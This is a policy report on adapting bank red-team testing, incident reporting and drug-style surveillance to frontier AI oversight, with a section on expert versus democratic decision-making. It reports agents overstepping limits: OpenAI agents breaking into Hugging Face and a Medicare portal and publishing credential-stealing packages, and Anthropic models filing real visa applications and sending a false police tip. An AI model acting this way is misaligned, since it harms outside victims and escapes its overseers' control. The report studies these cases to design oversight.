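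The bank sets up a small control team to manage the test under a code name. Only that team, the bank's management body, the hired specialists and the authority know about it. The employees who defend the bank's systems, known as the blue team, are not told, because they would be more alert than usual if they expected an attack.

Within six months of being notified, the bank must propose which critical functions to test. It has to list all its critical functions and give a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. The bank's management body and the authority must both approve the scope, which makes it harder for the bank to leave out a weak system unnoticed.

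An outside threat intelligence company then spends about four weeks finding out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it. The company looks for leaked passwords, revealing posts by employees and information for sale on the dark web. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. One may involve an invented future threat.

The testers, or red team, attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets known as flags. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that they have time to test the defences further in. The red team reports to the control team and the test manager at least weekly. Because an attack on live systems can crash them or expose data, the head of the control team can suspend the test, and outside testers must carry insurance.

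After the attack, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the blue team writes its own, listing the steps it detected and the log entries that recorded them. Both sides replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. They also work through weaknesses the test exposed and attacks the testers did not have time to try.

After the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

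Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly. It records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and the documents that the authority examined. The test has no pass mark, so a bank whose defences failed badly can receive the same attestation as one that kept the testers out. The attestation is meant to let authorities in other countries accept the test instead of ordering another. If the bank breaks the rules, the ECB can withhold the attestation or make the bank repeat the test.

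A British test follows much the same course and takes nine to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. Regulators then track the repairs for another six to 12 months, or longer.

### How the rules limit the bank's influence

A bank that pays its testers has the same conflict of interest as a developer that pays its verifier. Rules in the EU and Britain reduce this conflict. Before signing a contract with testers, an EU bank must show the authority that they are qualified. The team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. In Britain, the Bank of England accredits the testing companies. They must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has kept a vulnerable system out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable report.

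Having no pass mark also helps, because a lenient tester cannot sell a bank a pass the way rating agencies could sell top ratings. Leniency could still spare the bank expensive repairs, so British regulators urge firms to change testers between assessments and say they will question firms that do not.

The EU bars the significant banks that the ECB supervises from using their own staff as testers. Other financial companies may use their own staff with the relevant authority's approval, but they must bring in outside testers at least every third test and always get their threat intelligence from outside. A team that mixes staff and outsiders counts as internal. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) warns that internal testers already know what the bank can detect, and that they may have grown too used to its systems and habits to question them.

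### What the tests have found

The regulators' latest annual review, *2025 CBEST Thematic* (Bank of England, 2025), covers 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial institutions. The testers successfully used 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Firms had failed to install security updates, allowed weak passwords or given staff more access than they needed. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders, and some helpdesks did little to check who was calling. Poorly tuned monitoring let attacks continue unnoticed.

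FIN (2024), a financial news service, reported that the previous year's review had also found gaps in basic defences. The regulators publish their findings without naming firms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same firms failed twice, and the repeated gaps do not show that firms ignored their results. The regulators' explanation is that quick fixes often leave the underlying causes in place, such as poor records of which systems a firm has.

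The review also suggests why regulators learn more from testing firms than from asking them about themselves. Firms scored their own threat intelligence work above target in every area the regulators assessed. Those scores do not contradict the test results, because they measure how well a firm studies its attackers, not how well it keeps them out. But a regulator with only the scores could easily have missed the passwords in spreadsheets.

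Nobody has shown publicly how far the tests reduce losses. The Bank of England calls CBEST "highly effective", but the review gives no figures for attacks prevented or money saved, and does not report how many of the 13 tests reached their flags. Comparing tested banks with untested ones would be misleading, because regulators choose the largest banks, which are also attractive targets.

Authorities could find out more by testing similar banks in random order. They could then compare serious incidents at the banks already tested with those at the banks still waiting. Serious attacks may be too rare for this to show a clear difference, so authorities could also check whether a bank detects the testers sooner in its second test than in its first. Few banks are likely to have had two compulsory tests before 2028.

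### How a similar test could work for AI

In the EU, the AI Office could order the test, since it can already demand access to a model and appoint outside experts. Britain would need a new law to give a regulator that power, and the regulator could use AISI's staff as test managers. In the US, the regulator proposed in the MONITOR Act could do the same with staff from CAISSI. Each body would need people who can challenge the testers' plans, but it wouldn't have to carry out every attack itself.

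The test should cover the company as well as its models. Testers could place an agent they control inside a developer's research systems and have it leave messages for other agents and look for a way onto the internet, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Only a small control team would know about the test. It would measure how long the company's monitors took to notice the agent, and whether the people they alerted understood what they were seeing. OpenAI says it missed the significance of such signs before the break-in.

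It is harder to keep a test secret when the model is being tested. A bank can keep a simulated attack secret from its defenders, but a model may detect the test and behave differently. The banks' method therefore works better for testing a developer's staff and monitoring than for testing how a model behaves.

A three-year interval would be far too long for models that developers replace within months. But a full test before every release would be impractical, since the attack alone would take 12 weeks. European law already offers a way to combine full tests with shorter ones. Some of the institutions that settle financial trades must check for vulnerabilities each time they deploy new or changed software for a critical function. An AI regulator could adapt the rules as follows:

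| Trigger | Rule for financial companies | Possible rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | A full test at least every three years | A full test of the company's security and monitoring every year |
| New model | A vulnerability check before some institutions deploy new software | A shorter test before release |
| New tool | The same check before they deploy changed software | A shorter test before a model can, for example, make payments |
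| Incident | British regulators can request a full test | A full test of the safeguards that failed |

The report would identify the model version and its tools, the testers' access and computing budget, and any safeguards that the developer switched off for the test. It would record which flags the testers reached and which they missed, what the developer detected, how quickly it responded and why each defence failed. The developer would add a repair plan with deadlines and the names of those responsible.

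Financial regulators can publish useful lessons without naming firms because they supervise so many. But there are so few frontier AI developers that readers could often guess which one a report described. An AI regulator might as well name the company and publish the results in outline, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Some AI developers may already have to take part in bank tests. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank's contract with a technology supplier that supports a critical function must require the supplier to cooperate in the tests. This would probably apply to a developer whose model helped a bank process payments. But the test would cover only the risks to the bank, not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

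### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank needs a licence, and its supervisors deal with it throughout the year, so they already know its systems and managers when the test results arrive. They can also press for repairs using powers that don't depend on the test. Frontier AI developers have no such licence. AISI and CAISI cannot order repairs, and the AI Office's enforcement powers are only months old.

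Bank testers also know more than AI testers about the attackers they imitate. They can draw on records of real break-ins and on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. AI testers can study known jailbreaks in much the same way, but they have few real cases of AI agents escaping human control, so more of their scenarios would have to be speculative. Repairs to AI models are also less certain. A stolen password stops working once the bank replaces it, but a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a slightly different one.

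Tests of frontier models also have no agreed pass mark. Bank tests do not have one either, but they only have to show what the bank should repair, because supervisors apply other rules to decide whether it may stay open. A government deciding whether to allow the release of a new model needs to know how much remaining risk is acceptable, and a list of repairs would not settle that.

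## Monitoring after release: incident reports and repeated tests

An AI model can pass every test before release and still fail thousands of times in public use. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 independent tasks, picked at random from the kind of work it will do, and it fails none. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent, which allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses.

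More tests lower the limit in proportion. With 10,000 clean results it falls to about 0.03 per cent, and the evaluator would need about three million clean results to show that the model fails less than once in a million uses. Running that many tests may be possible with short questions that a computer can mark, but not with long agent tasks, some of which took up to 50 million tokens each in AISI's tests.

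Even the 0.3 per cent limit holds only while people use the model much as the evaluator tested it. A developer may later allow a text-only model to send emails or make payments, which gives it new ways to fail. New users may write in a language the evaluator did not test, and attackers choose the inputs most likely to break the safeguards. Once the developer releases a new version, the 1,000 results may describe a model that people no longer use. The tasks also have to be independent, because an evaluator may learn little more from 1,000 variations on ten questions than from the ten questions themselves.

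### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data.

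OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

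| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
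| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, which its staff found by going back through the records of billions of evaluation and training runs. It is less clear why the company took almost another month to tell Services Australia. It sent the warning at 2.42 am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

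The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government. Officials had good procedures for malicious hacking, but these were not designed to recognise an incident like this one, and officials did not consider its wider implications early enough.

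On 10 November the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations. One was to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Another could lead to a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date. Creating that duty would take legislation, which Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects in early 2027. The planned law would create an AI safety regulator, require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations, and impose civil penalties that the government has not yet specified.

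The review also recommends that the government exchange staff with frontier developers and encourage them to do research in Australia, to gain more influence over them. Exchanges carry the same risk of cultural capture as AISI's hiring from the laboratories, and a government trying to attract a company's investment may hesitate to fine it.

### Who must report an incident

Several governments already require or demand incident reports:

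| Source of the duty | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents", such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The AI Office, which can share some information with American regulators |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require physical harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services and attorney general, who may share it within government; the public gets a yearly summary |
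| US task force statement, October 2026 | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a system not yet built |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

The federal demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load, so it found the real one. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then called disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work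 with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building the reporting system.

The next day CAISSI and two security agencies published voluntary guidance that takes a broader view of what to report. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents.

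The Medicare breach would fit that definition, but the guidance did not exist in June and is not binding. California's law probably didn't cover the breach, because nobody was hurt. It is also doubtful that the EU's reporting duty applied, since the model was internal and the portal was outside Europe. Even if either duty had applied, the report would have gone to a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento, not to Services Australia, whose server was vulnerable.

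A shorter deadline would not have solved the main problem either, which was late detection. If New York's 72-hour deadline had started running on 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, eight weeks after the breach. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Hoefer writes that the company did not detect it until late September. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no incentive to look for incidents. LawAI, a legal research organisation, therefore recommends that California also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

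### The gaps in the European duty

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but the law may not have required it to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* traces the problem to the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which lawmakers wrote for finished AI systems, such as software for a particular job, and later applied to general-purpose models without adapting it. The break-in killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so the closest match in the definition is "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects.

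The European Commission has tried to close this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and neither text says what makes a breach serious. It is also unclear whether near misses count.

A second gap is that the Act may not cover unreleased models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. LawAI argues that OpenAI probably had a duty to report the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. If every agent had run on the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting it.

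Other incidents suggest that companies read the duty narrowly. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. The simplest fix would be for the Commission to state that the duty covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. Covering internal models that cause harm in Europe may require amending the Act.

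Incident reports also need follow-up. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a think tank policy brief, notes that EU law does not require an independent investigation after a serious incident, or require developers to share the lessons with one another. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

### How regulators watch medicines after approval

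Drug trials before approval are too small to reliably reveal rare side effects. A trial of 3,000 people could easily miss one that affects one patient in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence for as long as people take the drug.

The older way is passive surveillance, which means waiting for reports. In the US, drug manufacturers must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the reports of side effects they receive, and doctors and patients can report to it directly. A cluster of reports can reveal a danger that nobody suspected. But the FDA cannot calculate the rate of a side effect from these reports, because many cases go unreported, a patient may have fallen ill for some other reason, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble.

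Active surveillance means searching existing records for harm. The FDA's Sentinel system searches the insurance claims and health records of millions of patients. After the agency approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. It used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding with a new drug than with one whose risks they knew. A larger FDA study in 2014 found fewer strokes with dabigatran but more bleeding in the stomach and gut, which the first comparison had not found.

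None of the incident-reporting laws for AI requires developers to search for incidents. OpenAI found a breach that had gone unnoticed for weeks by searching its old runs, and a regulator could require such searches. For instance, after the Medicare breach came to light, it could have ordered every frontier developer to search its records for agents that had entered government websites.

Sentinel's records come mostly from insurers and health systems, which do not sell the drug under suspicion, whereas AI developers hold the records of their own models. A regulator would therefore need to check that a developer had searched its records properly. It could test whether the search finds agents that testers have planted, as in the exercise modelled on bank tests, or inspect a random sample of records itself.

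### What a full monitoring system would need

Mandatory reports work best when the law lists events that a company can recognise without much argument. LawAI suggests requiring reports of events such as a model getting round its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack or unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if nobody is harmed. California's present law makes some reports depend on whether an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can nearly always dispute. The law should also require the company to warn any victim directly, through a contact that someone monitors day and night.

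Staff and users also need a way to report problems, with protection against dismissal or lawsuits. An engineer may know that a monitor was switched off, while a nurse may notice that an AI tool keeps getting doses wrong. Often another company has built the tool on the developer's model, and the developer, that company and the user may each assume that someone else will report the problem. Participants at a government workshop in May 2026 raised this issue, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

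Usage data would let the regulator turn passive reports into rates. Fifty reports of failed payments would be one for every 200 payments if agents made 10,000 that month, but one for every 200,000 if they made ten million. Developers could supply monthly totals by model version, tool, language and type of task without handing over any conversations.

Regulators can also use the totals to tell when a model needs testing again. If its evaluators tested it mainly on English office work and a third of its users are now asking medical questions in Hindi, the old results no longer cover much of what it does. A regulator could add this kind of change in use to the triggers adapted from the bank rules (a new model, a new tool or an incident), along with a change to the filters, a published jailbreak that works on similar models, and a near miss. Developers would have to announce even updates that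 users might never notice.

A regulator does not need to run a full evaluation after every trigger. If an update raised the rate of some failure to 1 per cent, 300 suitable tests would catch at least one case about 95 per cent of the time. The regulator could run such a set automatically after each update, keep the questions secret, and order longer tests if a new kind of failure appeared. A set this short would miss rare failures, so the most capable models would still need a full evaluation at fixed intervals.

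The regulator also needs the power to act on what it learns. The AI Office has that power, but California's emergency services agency cannot demand a follow-up report under current law. LawAI proposes letting the agency compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts and publish what it finds. It also proposes requiring developers to keep the evidence of an incident for five years.

### Privacy, secrets and false alarms

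Searching records of AI use raises privacy concerns because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Sentinel offers a partial solution, because insurers and health systems keep the records, run the FDA's searches themselves and normally return only summary results. AI developers could do the same, and investigators would then read individual conversations only where a search had found signs of a serious incident. Regulators could begin with records of internal tests, where OpenAI found the Medicare breach. These records raise far fewer privacy concerns because the agent is usually working for the company's own staff.

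Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator than from the public, because a regulator can keep a report confidential. LawAI proposes confidential alerts to other developers whose systems have the same weakness, and anonymised findings for everyone else. Companies' fear of being sued is harder to deal with. As Hoefer points out, a candid report shows what a company's engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would look for. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies in November to limit liability in this way. The protection should not cover companies that report late, and it should not stop victims from claiming compensation. Otherwise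 a company could escape the consequences of a careless test by reporting it.

False alarms could overwhelm the system. Suppose one agent session in 100,000 involves a real intrusion, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of intrusions while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of innocent sessions. In ten million sessions it would catch 99 of the 100 intrusions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 would be real. If every alert went to the regulator, the serious cases would be hard to find.

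*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied nine safety-critical industries, discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. This combination would suit AI well. Companies would have to report confirmed incidents on the statutory list at once, and could voluntarily report near misses and odd behaviour in batches, which analysts would search for patterns. Someone would still have to decide how sensitive the monitors should be. A more sensitive setting catches more intrusions, but investigators also read the conversations of more people who have done nothing wrong.

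## The argument that expert oversight displaces democratic decisions

Choosing how sensitive a monitor should be is partly a value judgement, because it weighs people's privacy against the chance of catching another intrusion. Critics of expert oversight object that evaluators make such judgements all the time in the course of their technical work, although no voter or legislature has asked them to. The argument has four steps:

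1. Deciding what to test and how much risk to accept involves value judgements.
2. Experts make these decisions.
3. Outsiders cannot readily check them.
4. Experts therefore settle political questions without political authority.

The argument would apply even to an honest and well-run public laboratory.

Political theorists had this dispute long before AI. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl examined guardianship, the idea, as old as Plato, that the people with the most knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl replied that governing takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that having one is no evidence of having the other. He had already argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that physicists and strategists know what a warhead can do but are no better qualified than other citizens to decide which risks are worth running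 to deter an enemy.

Dahl accepted delegation as long as people kept the final decision, as a patient does who can refuse a doctor's advice. Under what he called guardianship, people hand over the final decision and cannot take it back. Much of the disagreement about AI oversight is over which of these it resembles.

*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) argues for combining expertise with public participation, but first sets out the case for expert leadership. On that view, scientific claims are true or false whatever the majority thinks, AI develops faster than legislatures can debate it, and exaggerated hopes and fears distort public opinion. The paper's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, in which epidemiologists' knowledge supposedly had to override public opinion on lockdowns. The example better supports Dahl's argument, because epidemiologists could estimate how many infections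 closing the schools would prevent but had no special knowledge of how many months of lost schooling that was worth.

### Narrow expertise and missing voices

Two critiques of AI policy, one American and one European, sound alike but call for different remedies.

In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) complains that US officials hand AI questions to technologists by default. Of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, 22 were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Congress also required the 12 leaders of a task force on a national AI research resource to be technical experts. The resource was meant to give researchers cheaper computing power, on the theory that high costs were shutting them out of the field. That claim is economic, but the task force spent only two paragraphs of a 104-page report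 establishing the problem. Representative Ted Lieu defended an expert agency on the grounds that "legislators lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines".

Mittelsteadt wants economists, lawyers and other specialists to join the technologists. This would probably produce better advice, but it would not answer Dahl's objection, because economists have no more right than computer scientists to decide how much risk the public should bear. Mittelsteadt also concedes that the existing bodies have little direct authority, so these examples are better evidence of whom officials listen to than of who makes the decisions.

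*Regulating AI without the people* (Alrawi, 2025) opens with Franciska Manuputty, a single mother in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority, using an algorithmic system that illegally included nationality as a variable, wrongly accused her of childcare benefit fraud and ordered her to repay €30,000. Alrawi argues that non-experts like Manuputty had little say in the EU's AI Act, while industry groups such as DigitalEurope helped to shape its wording, and calls the result a "technocratic drift".

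Part of this complaint is about lobbying, which would be a problem even if experts had no power. Elected politicians also passed the Act, by 523 votes to 46 in the European Parliament. The Dutch case complicates both sides' arguments. Democratic control did not prevent the harm, since the tax authority answered to elected ministers and parliament had pressed for a hard line on benefit fraud. But voters could remove the people Manuputty could blame, and after members of parliament and journalists exposed the scandal, the government resigned over it in January 2021.

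### Why a pass mark is a value judgement

Suppose a regulator tests 100 models in a year. Ten of them would give a terrorist serious help in making a biological weapon, and the other 90 would not. The test gives each model a danger score from 0 to 100, and the regulator blocks every model that reaches a certain score. Like any imperfect test, it gives some safe models higher scores than some dangerous ones. The results might look like this:

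| Score at which the regulator blocks a model | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (loose) | 5 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
| 60 (middle) | 3 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| 40 (strict) | 1 of 10 | 27 of 90 |

Moving from the loose mark to the middle one stops two more dangerous models and blocks seven more safe ones. That is worth doing only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 3.5 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Moving from the middle mark to the strict one stops another two dangerous models but blocks another 18 safe ones, so releasing a dangerous model would have to be at least nine times as bad.

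Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is twice as bad as blocking a safe one should therefore choose the loose mark. Someone who thinks it is five times as bad should choose the middle mark, and at 20 times as bad, the strict one. These three people could choose differently even if they agreed about every number in the table. They might learn from more research how much harm each error would do and who would suffer it, but they would still have to weigh a company's lost sales, or a patient's delayed treatment, against a small chance of mass death. A better test would make fewer errors of both kinds, but somebody would still have to choose between them unless it made none.

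In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas found the same choice in how measurements are made. She discusses a 1970s study in which rats ate dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists checked slides of their livers for tumours. Other pathologists later counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides, because some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline slide cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, while calling it harmless makes illness more likely. The pathologist has to choose between these risks before regulators receive the tumour counts.

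People who mark AI tests face borderline cases too. In the international joint tests, for example, the automated judge and the human reviewer disagreed about a reply on testing a man's hair. Evaluators who share an outlook may all judge such cases the same way without noticing that they have made a choice.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas lets values affect how much evidence a scientist demands but not count as evidence, so scientists may not simply find whatever suits their politics. An evaluator who dreads biological weapons may ask for 10,000 test results with no dangerous answers, instead of 1,000, before calling a model safe. But the evaluator would be wrong to mark a harmless answer as dangerous out of a belief that the developer deserves a setback.

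Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, had answered an earlier version of this argument in 1956. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. An AI evaluator who took this advice would publish the whole table instead of a pass or a fail. That is good practice, and it moves the largest value judgement to someone who can be held accountable for it. The evaluator still makes smaller value judgements in choosing the tasks, the token limit and the marking rules, all before there is any probability to report. AISI's results show how much the token limit alone can matter.

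A legislature could also settle the largest judgement in advance. If it told the regulator to treat releasing a dangerous model as ten times as bad as blocking a safe one, the regulator could work out from the table that the strict mark was best. The Netherlands has done something similar for floods. A law that took effect in 2017 set a maximum probability of failure for each stretch of the country's main flood defences. It aimed to limit the yearly risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for everyone living behind them. Engineers then work out how high and strong each dike has to be.

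AI regulators have no long record of disasters to estimate such probabilities from, so a legal limit of 1 in 100,000 would mean little for a new model today. But legislators can still say which error they fear more, and by roughly how much. Testing therefore does involve value judgements, but only the smaller ones have to be left to experts.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress contains a threshold of this kind. Kalkar and colleagues summarise it as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The draft's wording, quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), is a little broader. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion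 in property damage, in a single incident. This definition includes serious injuries as well as deaths, and it would allow the government to act before anyone had died.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to show that the danger was imminent and persuade a federal court to block the model, and that no other agency or official could suspend it.

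The number came from legislators. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as Senate Bill 53, does use the same figures in its definition. But in July 2025, while the bill was before the Assembly, a committee analysis gave the number of deaths as 100 (California Assembly, 2025). New York's original RAISE Act also used 100, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). No experiment could have shown California's legislators that they should halve the number, which was a political choice they had the authority to make.

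Legislators, not evaluators, made a bigger choice when New York amended its law. They removed the original version's ban on large developers releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

The definition favours some lives over others in ways that a busy legislator could miss. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, an average of ten deaths a year. Another has an even chance each year of causing an accident that kills 40 people, an average of 20. Only the first model could meet the threshold, although the second would kill more people on average. A medical tool that killed one patient in each of 5,000 separate incidents would not meet it either. There are good reasons to single out large disasters, which can overwhelm hospitals and may be impossible to reverse, but doing so is still a value judgement.

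The draft also leaves open whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "material" and whether a danger that might arrive in three months is "imminent". A judge would ultimately decide, but only in cases that the Commerce Department brought, and the department would depend heavily on outside evaluators to find them. Stanciuc reports that these evaluators would have to warn the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to Stanciuc, one of Hashim's objections is that evaluators could certify themselves.

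Anthropic (2026) had published the ideas behind the draft in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework lists several ways to stop a regulator from overreaching. One of them, "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on a procedural failure, such as a missing report, or if the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Private evaluators and the company itself would then decide what counted as significant, which is a political judgement, even though they are less accountable to voters than the regulator is. Officials who disagreed could do little.

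The framework offers this as one option among several and describes the choice as a trade-off between inadequately safeguarded models and overbroad regulation, the same trade-off as in the table of pass marks. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He also said the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model.

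### How Europe hands legal requirements to standards committees

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to decide who gets a welfare benefit. They must check their data for bias, make human oversight possible, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable". The Act does not define either term. Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

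A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must treat it as complying with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver describes standards as the main means by which the law will apply in practice. Companies may prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra expense and uncertainty. The developer of a hiring tool normally checks the tool against the requirements itself, so no public official has to examine it before it goes on sale.

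In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. National bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts to the committee and later vote on the finished text. The Commission then decides whether to list each standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only that listing gives it legal effect.

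*Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of the drafting committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and about 9 per cent represented civil society. The count doesn't show how any member argued or voted, and the committee needs the knowledge of people who build AI systems. But drafting takes years of meetings, which favours companies because they can pay engineers to attend them all.

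Some of the committee's choices directly affect people's rights. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that company records rate 50 of the men and 30 of the women as qualified. A tool that follows the records perfectly will shortlist 50 men and 30 women. If a standard instead required equal numbers, say 40 of each, the tool would have to reject ten men who were rated as qualified and shortlist ten women who were not. Supporters of the first rule will say that it treats equally qualified people alike. Supporters of the second may reply that the records reflect years of biased promotion. Engineers can calculate the effects of either rule, but people choosing between them are disagreeing about what is just. EU equality law limits what a committee could recommend, and courts make the final decision, though a rejected applicant would first have to find out what the tool had done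 and then sue.

Human oversight raises similar questions. A caseworker who has to approve 200 automated recommendations a day has about two minutes for each. Whether that counts as oversight depends on how many wrongly refused benefit claims a society will accept to save on salaries.

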